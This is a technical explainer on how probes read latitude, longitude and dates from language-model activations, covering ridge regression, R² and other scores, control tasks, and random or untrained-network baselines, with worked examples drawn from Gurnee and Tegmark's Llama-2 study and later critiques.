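# Baselines and controls for probes that read coordinates and dates from language models

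## What a coordinate or date probe measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or a fragment of a longer one. The model starts with a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector, first by adding information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and then by further arithmetic. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters whose weights Meta has released, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 unlabeled numbers.

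A probe is a simple regression that predicts a known quantity from a model's activations. For example, a researcher collects several thousand cities with their latitudes, runs each name through the model, records the activation at one layer, and fits the regression on most of the cities, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the regression predicts the latitudes of the remaining cities well, latitude is decodable at that layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's 4,096 numbers recovers it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), a preprint, describes how the use of probes has shifted. Researchers first used them to diagnose what information a layer makes available, but have since come to offer probe scores as evidence of what a model "represents". Probes need controls because this is a much stronger claim.

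For places and dates, the claim goes back mainly to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (preprint 2023, ICLR 2024), in which Gurnee and Tegmark set out to extract "an actual map of the world" from the Llama-2 models. They released their data, and later critics have run many of their own controls on it.

### The names and the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets, each a list of names with a known position in space or time.

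| Dataset | Entities | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 |

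The world list comes from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and mixes towns with lakes, buildings and other structures. It includes only places whose English Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views over 2018–2020, a rough proxy for whether a place would have appeared in a language model's training data. The list of historical figures contains the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, using the index of a person's Wikidata entry as an admittedly imperfect measure of fame. The New York list comes from the city's open data and covers schools, churches, bridges and public housing, most of them obscure.

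Some details of these lists affect all later work that uses them. About a quarter of the place names in the world list originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The authors changed these to forms like "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but the state is still in the string. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country, and a regression could exploit this imbalance. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a preprint, still uses the lists, taking 29,503 artworks and 17,381 places in the mainland United States for new work on Llama-2-7B.

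Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved each layer's activation at the name's last token. The last token is the natural choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier position has access to the whole name.

### The regression

The probe itself is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Put the activations in a table A with one row per entity and one column per number in the activation, and the true coordinates or dates in a table Y. The fit looks for the weights W that solve

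$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions AW on the training items. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. At λ = 0 the formula gives ordinary least squares. As λ rises, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe relies less on quirks of its training items. A probe can easily fit such quirks because it has many weights for each coordinate, 4,096 on the 7B model and 8,192 on the 70B model.

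Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out validation on the training items, without using the test items. For each candidate λ, this method predicts every training item from a fit to all the others and adds up the errors. It then selects the λ with the smallest total. An algebraic shortcut gives all the errors for a candidate from a single fit, so the procedure takes little compute even with tens of thousands of items.

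### Three ways to score it

Suppose four held-out places lie at latitudes 0, 20, 40 and 60, and a probe predicts 10, 15, 45 and 50.

Held-out R² compares the squared error with the spread of the true values. The errors are 10, 5, 5 and 10 degrees, and their squares add up to 250. The true latitudes have a mean of 30, and their squared distances from it add up to 2,000. R² is therefore 1 − 250/2,000, or 0.875. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that predicts 30 every time scores 0, and a probe with a larger squared error scores below zero.

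Spearman correlation measures only how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the true values. The probe above puts all four places in the right order from south to north, so its Spearman correlation is 1. If it had swapped the middle two, the correlation would be 0.8. A probe that predicted 28, 29, 31 and 32 would also have a Spearman correlation of 1, even though its R² would be only 0.135.

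Gurnee and Tegmark added a metric called proximity error. For each entity, it is the share of all predictions that are closer to the entity's true position than the entity's own prediction is. If a probe places a town 300 km from its true position, and 70 of the 1,000 predictions in the test set fall within 300 km of that position, the proximity error is 0.07. Lower is better, and random performance is 0.5. They added it because a 500 km error matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. On world places, with the ordinary split, all three Llama-2 models score about 0.07 averaged over countries.

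### How a score near 0.9 leaves errors of hundreds of kilometres

The toy probe above had an R² of 0.875 even though it missed by 7.5 degrees on average, which is more than 800 km. R² can be high despite such large errors because it measures squared error relative to the spread of the targets, and the places in a world dataset are spread over the whole globe. An R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, so the root-mean-square error is about 32% of the targets' standard deviation (the square root of 0.1). If the latitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the error is 7.9 degrees, or nearly 900 km. An error of 100 km would require an R² of about 0.999.

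Real probes behave much like this. Barenholtz refitted the Llama-2-7B probes on the released names and came within about 0.01 of the published scores. On a subset of 5,984 held-out places, the R² was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, and the median error was 758 km. In a separate run with random splits, both coordinates scored 0.89, and the median errors were 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. For historical figures, a probe with an R² of 0.78 had a median error of 95 years, which is small enough to tell a Roman from a Victorian but longer than most lifetimes.

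A predictor that gave the centre of New York City for every New York address would have an R² of about zero, but its error would never exceed a few tens of kilometres. A low R² on the city list can therefore go with far smaller errors in kilometres than a high R² on the world list, so R² scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint, argues more generally that a probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simpler inputs would predict the same target on the same data.

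### What Gurnee and Tegmark found

These are the held-out R² values of the linear probes, taken 60% of the way up the stack of layers.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
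| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models score higher on every list. Within a model, scores rise through roughly the first half of the layers and then level off, which fits earlier work on how models recall facts. Scores are lowest for New York City, which the authors attribute to the obscurity of the places. The relative gain from model size is also largest there, with the 70B model scoring about 50% higher than the 13B.

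Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the probe's scores, so whatever the probe reads is already present when the model processes the name alone. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than the authors expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered them by somewhat less.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found that more flexible nonlinear probes gain little, and that probes generalize to some degree to held-out regions and kinds of entity. From these and the earlier results, they concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time at several scales. The strength of their claims varied. In the preprint abstract, they wrote of "literal world models". In the conference abstract, they instead reported evidence that models learn "more coherent and grounded representations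 that reflect the real world". In their discussion, they say that they conjecture, but do not show, that these representations underlie a fuller causal model used for inference and prediction.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A high probe score shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. A layer can contain information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls "leftover."

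In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, which are much smaller networks than Llama-2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some encoders on ordinary data and others only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense scored 81.1% on one encoder trained on ordinary data and 81.0% on its past-tense counterpart, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the same kind of encoder started with random vectors and was trained on ordinary data, tense accuracy was about 63%.

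Current work reports far higher scores, but there is still a gap between decoding coordinates and showing that the model uses them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a preprint, reports a linear readout that recovers the latitude and longitude of held-out Manhattan street intersections at an R² of 0.988, but states that it has not shown the model exploiting that layout. The paper's evidence of causal use comes from a different experiment.

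Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that Llama-2 uses the location and date information that probes can read. They searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that track location or date fairly well on their own. In Llama-2-7B, they then fixed one such date neuron at a range of values while the model completed a sentence giving the year of a famous song, film or book. The predicted decade shifted in all three cases. This is causal evidence, but it covers only one neuron and three titles, and it doesn't directly test the direction the probe learned. The evidence for location is harder to interpret. When they set one location neuron to zero, the model's predictions worsened most on climate classifications and temperatures. With another, they worsened most on phrases that were mostly like "one of the oldest cities in Europe". A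 neuron that distinguished only broad regions could produce the same pattern.

A probe that appears to decode position may instead be reading a quantity correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), another preprint, gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed because the activations identify the word, even if they don't separately encode its category. Probe results for coordinates and dates have five rival explanations of this kind.

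- The probe fits noise: with thousands of weights to adjust, a regression may find a workable combination in almost any rich set of features, including those of a network that nobody has trained.
- The spelling of the name gives the answer, as when "Iowa's" appears in the string or a surname belongs to one part of the world.
- Word associations suffice, because neighbouring places and people of the same era turn up in text alongside much the same vocabulary.
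- The model stores only country or century labels, and the probe supplies the geometry by learning a latitude or a year for each label.
- The split leaks, so that a test item has a close relative in the training data, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of an artist's works on one side of the split and all the buildings of one New York complex together.

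## How the number of features and the ridge penalty affect R²

Training R² is computed on the items used to fit the probe, while held-out R², the measure used so far, is computed on new items. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training targets fairly closely even when the features are unrelated to them. Adding useless features therefore raises training R², but it lowers held-out R².

### Least squares on pure noise

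If a researcher gives each of 1,000 towns 500 random numbers and fits latitude to them by ordinary least squares, training R² will be about 0.50, even though the numbers are unrelated to location. The 1,000 latitudes, measured from their mean, form a vector in 1,000-dimensional space. The predictions that 500 weights can produce form a 500-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point in it nearest to the true latitudes. A subspace with half the dimensions captures, on average, half the squared length of a vector unrelated to it, and that fraction is the training R².

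On new towns the same weights do harm. For n training items, p normally distributed noise features and a target with variance σ², the preprint *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives these expected squared errors:

$$\text{training} = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right) \qquad \text{held-out} = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

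The second formula starts from σ², the error of a predictor that always answers with the mean. The rest is error added by fitted weights that should be zero. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), another preprint, gives a short proof of this extra term. If X is the matrix of training features, the errors in the fitted weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For normally distributed features with covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). A new item's features also have covariance Σ, which cancels the Σ⁻¹, so each of the p features adds σ²/(n − p − 1) to the error.

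With 1,000 towns, fitting 500 noise features adds 500/499 of the target's variance to the held-out error. This makes the error about twice that of a constant guess, so held-out R² is about −1.0. With 900 noise features, training R² would rise to 0.90 and held-out R² would fall to about −9.

The world places training set has about 31,700 names, 80% of the total. If the 8,192 numbers in a Llama-2-70B activation were pure noise, least squares would have a training R² of about 0.26 and a held-out R² of about −0.35. For the 7B model's 4,096 numbers, the figures are 0.13 and −0.15. Fitting noise therefore can't explain Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out score of 0.911 if the test places are independent of the training places.

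### How extra width can still raise a held-out score

Features that each carry a little information about latitude can also give a high R² when combined. If each feature is the latitude plus independent noise with 99 times the latitude's variance, a single feature predicts latitude with an R² of only 0.01. Averaging k of them divides the noise variance by k, so the R² becomes k/(k + 99). That is 0.50 for 100 features, 0.75 for 300 and 0.98 for 4,096, as long as the training set is large enough for the regression to find good weights.

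A wide enough probe in this example would score better than the one on Llama-2-70B, even though none of its features resembles a map. Extra features raise held-out R² a lot when they carry many weak clues, because the regression sums them, but extra noise features don't raise it. A real activation could hold thousands of such clues about the letters in a name or the words that usually appear near it, and even random functions of the name carry some. Because of this effect, Barenholtz compares his representations at equal width as well as at full width.

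### What the ridge penalty removes

Ridge regression limits how much the probe can draw on each direction in the activations. A singular value decomposition rewrites the activation table as a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value d that measures how much the activations vary along it. In these terms, the predictions of ridge regression on its training items are

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}\,u_j\,(u_j^Ty)$$

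Here u_j lists the training items' positions along direction j, scaled to length one, and u_jᵀy measures how closely the target follows those positions. The fraction in front is the shrinkage factor. It is nearly 1 when d² is far above λ, which leaves the direction's contribution almost unchanged. It is one half when d² equals λ and close to zero when d² is far below λ.

Adding up the shrinkage factors gives the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

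$$\text{df}(\lambda)=\sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}$$

If three directions have d² equal to 100, 10 and 1, and λ is 10, the factors are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. They add up to 1.5, so a probe with three weights has 1.5 effective degrees of freedom, compared with three at λ = 0. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines effective degrees of freedom more generally, through the covariance between each training target and the prediction for the same item. They therefore measure how much the predictions fit the noise in the training data.

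In the example with 1,000 towns and 500 noise features, each feature with a variance of 1, the averages work out as follows.

| λ | Effective degrees of freedom | Training R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 426 | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| 1,000 | 219 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the features are pure noise, the best prediction for every town is the mean, so the best penalty is infinitely large. In practice, validation on the training items leads to one of the larger candidate penalties, and held-out R² is about zero.

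Only some directions in real activations help predict latitude, but at a given penalty the shrinkage factor depends only on how much the activations vary along a direction. A strong penalty can therefore shrink a direction's coefficient almost to zero if the activations vary little along it, even when the direction predicts latitude precisely.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

A researcher who tries 30 penalties and reports the one with the best test score has used the test items for fitting. Choosing a layer by its test score does the same. Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true R² of 0.50, and that the small test set gives each measured score a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will average 0.54. With 80 layers, as in Llama-2-70B, the highest would average nearly 0.55.

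Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated, and choosing the best layer on test data inflates R² less than it would if the errors were independent. The inflation also shrinks as the test set grows. For an R² near 0.9 on the roughly 7,900 test places in the world dataset, the standard error is about 0.002. Selection on test data matters more for a small dataset or a test on a single region.

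Barenholtz avoids the problem by splitting the training partition again, with 80% for fitting and 20% for validation. He scores each saved layer on the validation items, refits the probe for the best layer on the whole training partition and scores it once on the test items. For Llama-2-7B, he selects layer 24 this way for both places and historical figures. When he holds out whole continents or periods, he fixes the layer in advance, because the training partition contains items from all of them and using it to choose the layer would leak information about the held-out groups.

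The same λ can also affect representations of different width differently, which makes them harder to compare. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies each d² by 100, so the same λ then shrinks the weights far less. A penalty that is too weak lowers held-out R² more for wider representations. Suppose that the best possible weights would leave 10% of the variance unexplained in both a 300-number and a 4,096-number representation. With 5,000 training places and no penalty, the formula above gives the narrow one a held-out R² of 0.89 and the wide one 0.45, though the two are equally informative. A penalty that is too strong lowers R² most when the information is spread across many low-variance directions.

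The remedy is to tune λ separately for each representation, using only the training items, over a range wide enough that the chosen value isn't at either end. Barenholtz does this with 29 candidate values from 0.01 to 100,000.

An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from five small language models and from Word2Vec, a set of fixed word vectors. Its linear probe was a Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. It used the same untuned penalty for every model, although the number of features ranged from 300 to 1,024. With the Lasso, BERT-Large had a lower mean error than Word2Vec, 3,077 km against 3,447 km. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the lower error, 2,612 km against 3,315 km. The penalty can't be the only explanation for this reversal, because the two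 probes differ in kind, but a ranking that changes with the probe is weak evidence about which model contains more geographic information.

### Probes with more weights, and with fewer

If a probe's score depended on its capacity to memorize, the score should change a lot when that capacity changes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by both increasing and decreasing the capacity.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* also trained a probe with more capacity, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. On the 7B model, it has about a million weights, compared with 8,192 for the linear probe for latitude and longitude together. Across three models and six datasets, the network had a higher R² than the linear probe in nine of the 18 cases and a lower one in the rest. Its largest gain was 0.020, on world places with the 13B model (0.896 to 0.916) and on United States places with the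 7B model. Its largest loss was 0.097, on headlines with the 7B model (0.564 to 0.467), which looks like overfitting. These results are decent evidence that a linear probe can extract most of the place and date information in the activations. They don't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on country labels, because a weighted sum of labels is also linear.

To reduce the probe's capacity, they fitted it on only the first k principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that this method is closely related to ridge regression by writing both with the same formula, in which a shrinkage factor scales each component's contribution. Ridge lowers these factors gradually, while a principal-component probe sets the first k to 1 and the rest to 0.

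Gurnee and Tegmark found that Spearman correlation rises much faster than R² as the number of components, k, increases. They infer that the model represents space and time explicitly, since this information must account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components. They also infer that the probe needs its additional weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. The first several components separate kinds of entity, which would explain why a handful isn't enough.

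The gap between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spearman correlation would rise faster than R² at small k even if the probe had no conversion to learn. On new items from the same population, a least-squares predictor's R² is close to the square of its Pearson correlation with the truth, and Spearman correlation is usually close to Pearson. A correlation of 0.5 therefore goes with an R² of about 0.25, and 0.7 with about 0.49. The presence of the signal in high-variance directions is more informative, but differences between countries or continents could also explain it.

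Barenholtz reduced each representation to 300 principal components, fitted on training items, to match the number of dimensions in the static word vectors in his comparison. Each pair in this table gives latitude, then longitude.

| Model and target | All features | 300 components |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, places | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B, places | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
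| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Cutting more than nine tenths of Llama's features lowers R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the number of weights explains very little of these scores. Accuracy within countries falls more. Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. For Llama-2-7B, going from all features to 300 principal components reduced this correlation from 0.35 to 0.29 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude. The order of places within a country seems to depend partly on low-variance directions, which a principal-component cut discards first. Matching the width also equalizes only the number of weights, since each component combines all 4,096 original numbers.

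Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, ran a related check on models that process images. They trained a probe to predict where a photograph was taken, ranked the numbers in the activation by the size of their coefficients, and refitted the probe using only the highest-ranked ones. The top 40% or so gave nearly the maximum R² in all five models. For two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the top 10% gave 90% of the maximum. They conclude that a compact subset of the activation holds the geographic information.

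A curve of this shape can arise without a compact subset of especially informative features. In the example of faint hints above, every feature is equally informative, so any 358 of 3,584 features (the width of the larger Qwen model) would give about 80% of the full R², and any 40% of them would give 96%. The natural comparison is therefore with randomly chosen features. Coefficient size is also an unreliable guide to importance, because a feature that varies little needs a large coefficient to affect the prediction.

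The smallest possible probe is a single neuron. Gurnee and Tegmark treat the trained probe as an approximate upper bound on what the model represents and individual neurons as a lower bound, because the neurons' weights come only from training on next-token prediction. The output of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fitting a line from that output to the release year would give an R² of about 0.6, compared with 0.788 for the full probe.

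The neurons were chosen for their similarity to the probe from about 350,000 in the 7B model, but luck can't explain a correlation of 0.77. If none of the neurons had anything to do with dates, the highest correlation among them over 31,321 titles would be only about 0.03. The neuron that reaches 0.77 therefore responds to something that changes with the decade, which might be the date itself or the vocabulary of an era.

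### Larger models are also wider

Larger models get higher probe scores, but they also give the probe more features. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) extended the world places probe to much smaller models from about ten families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT. Held-out R² rose consistently with size in nearly all the families, and even tiny models gave a recognizable map. The maps come from each model's best layer, usually the last, and the paper doesn't describe a separate validation set for choosing it.

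Godey and colleagues tested whether the number of features explained the trend by concatenating each activation with a copy of itself, which doubles the number of features without adding information. Scores fell slightly for every model they tested, and they concluded that the number of features alone wasn't responsible for the trend.

Duplicating the features is too easy a check to pass. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) points out that ridge gives identical features identical coefficients. Splitting a weight equally between two copies halves the sum of squares, so a probe on the duplicated features is equivalent to the original probe with λ halved. A wider model might gain from new directions that carry weak information about the target, but duplication adds no new directions. The check can rule out an effect of the number of columns alone, which ridge theory already excludes.

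Other comparisons are stronger evidence that scores depend on more than the number of features. In Godey and colleagues' tests, BERT-Large, with 1,024 features, did as well as Pythia-1B, with 2,048. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B both have 4,096 features and 32 layers, yet Gurnee and Tegmark found a striking gap between the two families, which they attribute to Llama-2's training on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. With 300 components each, Llama-2-7B still scores higher on latitude than Pythia-2.8B (0.86 versus 0.74). Width might, however, account for part of the gain from Llama-2-7B to 70B on world places, because that gain is only 0.03 and Barenholtz's change in width moved scores by nearly as much.

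Godey and colleagues also found that larger Pythia models had smaller errors on every continent, but that these errors became more unequal across countries and continents, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient measures relative inequality, so it can rise while every region improves, if regions well covered in the training text improve faster. Places were somewhat easier to locate if their country's name appeared often in an extract of Pythia's training text, while a place's population made no difference.

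### Control tasks, and why shuffled coordinates prove little

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard test of a probe's capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes did part-of-speech tagging, labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might be a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can score well on this task only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

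On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have memorized most of the answers. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely lowering accuracy. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights much as ridge does, also raised selectivity at some settings. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

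The control also changed how ELMo's first and second layers compared. The second layer was slightly less accurate than the first on the real tags, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was slightly more accurate because probes can identify words more easily from it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on random labels can only come from the probe. A probe that prompted the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Memorization is easier when the activation identifies the word, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe.

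A more basic problem with controls for coordinates and dates is that memorization cannot raise the control score. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. "Dog" occurs in both sets, so a probe that memorizes its random tag in training gets it right in testing. In the world places data, each place belongs to either the training set or the test set, so the share is zero. If a researcher shuffles the coordinates, nothing in the training data can predict the random location assigned to a new town. The control's expected R² is zero at best, however much the probe memorizes and whatever the activations contain, so subtracting it would not lower a real probe's R² of 0.9.

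Liétard and colleagues permuted the coordinates ten times, kept the random split of cities, and reported the real probe's reduction in error as a share of the control error. With the Lasso, the control error was between 6,870 and 7,070 km for all six sets of vectors, so dividing by it barely changes the comparison between models.

The control made the results more misleading when the probe was a neural network. For all five language models, the network had larger real errors than the Lasso but a better "error reduction". On BERT-Large, its real error was 3,315 km, compared with 3,077 km for the Lasso, but its error reduction was 0.585, compared with 0.555. The network fits noise more readily, which raised its control error to 7,997 km and made its real error look small by comparison.

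A shuffle is still a useful check on the code, since a clearly positive R² would point to a fault such as scoring the probe on its own training items. To measure memorization, though, the random labels must be assigned to something that training and test items share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a preprint on reasoning models, uses two such controls for a probe that predicts whether the activation at a given point in a chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer. One control gives all activations at the same position in the chain a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among those activations. Both reuse the penalty chosen for the real probe, so the control can't shrink its predictions to a constant.

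The design also applies to places. Assigning one random pair of coordinates to all the towns in a country would measure how well a probe can identify each town's country and map it to an arbitrary location. Shuffling the true coordinates among the towns of each country would preserve the country's location but break the link between each town and its position within the country, so any advantage of the real probe over this control would have to come from that link.

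## Random features and untrained networks

Probing papers use the word "random" for three baselines that behave differently.

- Noise vectors are fresh random numbers for each place, with no connection to its name.
- A random function of the input computes features from the name by arbitrary rules that nobody has trained. It might assign each token a fixed random vector, for example, and add up the vectors of the tokens in a name.
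- An untrained network is a random function with a real model's architecture. Some or all of its weights are random numbers.

A probe on noise vectors does no better on new places than predicting the mean, as the example with 500 noise features showed. Random functions and untrained networks can do much better, because they give similar features to places with similar names. Garg notes that earlier work on sentence encoders found high probe accuracy even when the encoder was random. A trained model's R² of 0.9 is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds the R² from random functions on the same names.

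### Why random projections preserve linear information

A random projection multiplies a table of features by a matrix of random numbers. Suppose the table X has one row per place and one column per token in the vocabulary, and each entry counts how often that token occurs in the place's name. Multiplying X by a random matrix R with 4,096 columns gives a table Z = XR, where each column is a random weighted sum of the token counts. A ridge probe makes nearly the same predictions from Z as from X.

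This works because ridge predictions depend on the features only through inner products, which measure how similar two items are. The ridge formula given earlier is equivalent to

$$\hat{y}(x)=k(x)^T(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

where K contains the inner product of every pair of training items, and k(x) contains the inner products of a new item x with each training item. If the entries of R are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/4,096, each inner product after the projection equals the original one on average. For two items of length one, the typical error is about 0.02, so the probe works from almost the same similarities as before. With only 100 columns the typical error would be at least 0.10, and the probe would lose more.

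### How random embeddings can place unseen Iowa counties

The world places list includes names like "Iowa's Dallas County". Suppose half the counties in a dataset are in Iowa, with an average latitude of 42 degrees, and half are in Texas, with an average of 32. Within each state, the latitudes have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. Each token has a random vector of 4,096 numbers with a length of about one, and each county's representation is the sum of the vectors for the tokens in its name.

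Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The inner product of the "Iowa" vector with itself is about 1, while its inner product with any other token's vector is about 0, give or take 0.016. A probe can therefore use the weights

$$w = 5\,v_{\text{Iowa}} - 5\,v_{\text{Texas}}$$

and add a constant of 37. It then predicts about 42 degrees for every name that contains "Iowa" and about 32 for every name that contains "Texas". The small inner products between different tokens add an error of roughly a quarter of a degree.

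The predictions are just as good for Iowa counties that were not in the training set, since the probe needs only the token "Iowa". The difference between the states accounts for 25 of the 27.25 square degrees of variance in latitude, so held-out R² is about 0.92. The random vectors contain no geography. The probe learned from its training counties that names with the token "Iowa" lie near 42 degrees, and it has no information about where a county lies within Iowa. Other tokens can even make its predictions worse. If "Dallas" occurs mostly in the names of Texan places, the fit will give that token a southern contribution and put Iowa's Dallas County too far south.

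In a transformer, the probe reads the activation at the last token, which is "County" for all these names. At layer 0 that activation is the same for every county, so information about "Iowa" can reach it only through attention. An untrained network usually spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token receives roughly the average of their vectors, multiplied by a random matrix. This is close to the sum in the example followed by a random projection. The size of the contribution from "Iowa" depends on the scale of the random weights. If that contribution accounts for little of the activation's variance, a strong ridge penalty can remove it.

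### Untrained networks keep the whole input

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), a preprint, proves a more general result about transformers. If the weights are drawn from any continuous distribution, with probability one no two input sequences produce the same activation at the last token. The proof requires only an ordinary width and at least one attention head in each block, and the result holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also proves that each layer of a transformer at initialization maps distinct inputs to distinct activations. In principle, the last-token activation of an untrained Llama-2 would therefore contain enough information to identify every place name in full.

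The Iowa probe works because the random features are sums over tokens, which gives names that share a token a shared component. Distinct activations alone would not be enough. A hash function also gives practically every name its own output, but the hashes of "Iowa's Dallas County" and "Iowa's Polk County" are unrelated, so a probe trained on hashes would learn nothing about new counties.

These proofs also show why "the activations contain information about location" is too weak a claim. Garg cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a network's computations on a name can't add information about the town's location that the name itself lacked. An untrained network preserves its whole input, so its activations contain as much information about a town's location as a trained model's do. The two networks differ in what a simple probe can extract. As Garg points out,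 predicting where an unfamiliar town lies takes knowledge that isn't in the probe's training data. A trained model may have that knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### What each randomization isolates

An untrained-model baseline can randomize different parts of the system, and its score means something different in each case.

| Randomized part | What stays intact | What the result measures |
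|---|---|---|
| All weights | The text, the tokenizer and the architecture | How well the identity and order of tokens predict the target |
| All layers above the embeddings | The trained token vectors as well | What training stored for individual tokens, plus token identity |
| One block of layers | All the other trained weights | How much the score depends on that block's learned computation |
| The axes of the activation space, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | Whether single neurons matter |
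| The coordinates, by shuffling them among places | All the trained activations | Faults in the code or the split |

A network whose weights are all random still has one trained part, the tokenizer. Its vocabulary comes from the statistics of a corpus, so a frequent name like "Iowa" is likely to be a single token, while an obscure name is split into several. The probe can use a name more easily when it is a single token.

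A random rotation multiplies the activation table A by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity. This leaves the inner products unchanged, since (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. A ridge probe with the same λ therefore makes the same predictions before and after rotation, so its score on rotated activations can't serve as a baseline. Rotation is a sensible test for claims about individual neurons, such as the Llama-2-7B neuron whose output has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, because it mixes each neuron with thousands of others. It also affects the Lasso, whose penalty depends on the choice of axes.

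Liétard and colleagues call the last row of the table a "random control". This control keeps the trained representations, so it cannot measure how much a random function of a city's name would predict.

Dividing by this control can change the ranking of models. With the Lasso on 249 countries and territories, Word2Vec had a lower error than BERT-Large on the real coordinates (4,379 km against 4,488 km). But its error reduction was smaller (0.395 against 0.465), because its error on shuffled coordinates was also lower (7,234 km against 8,394 km).

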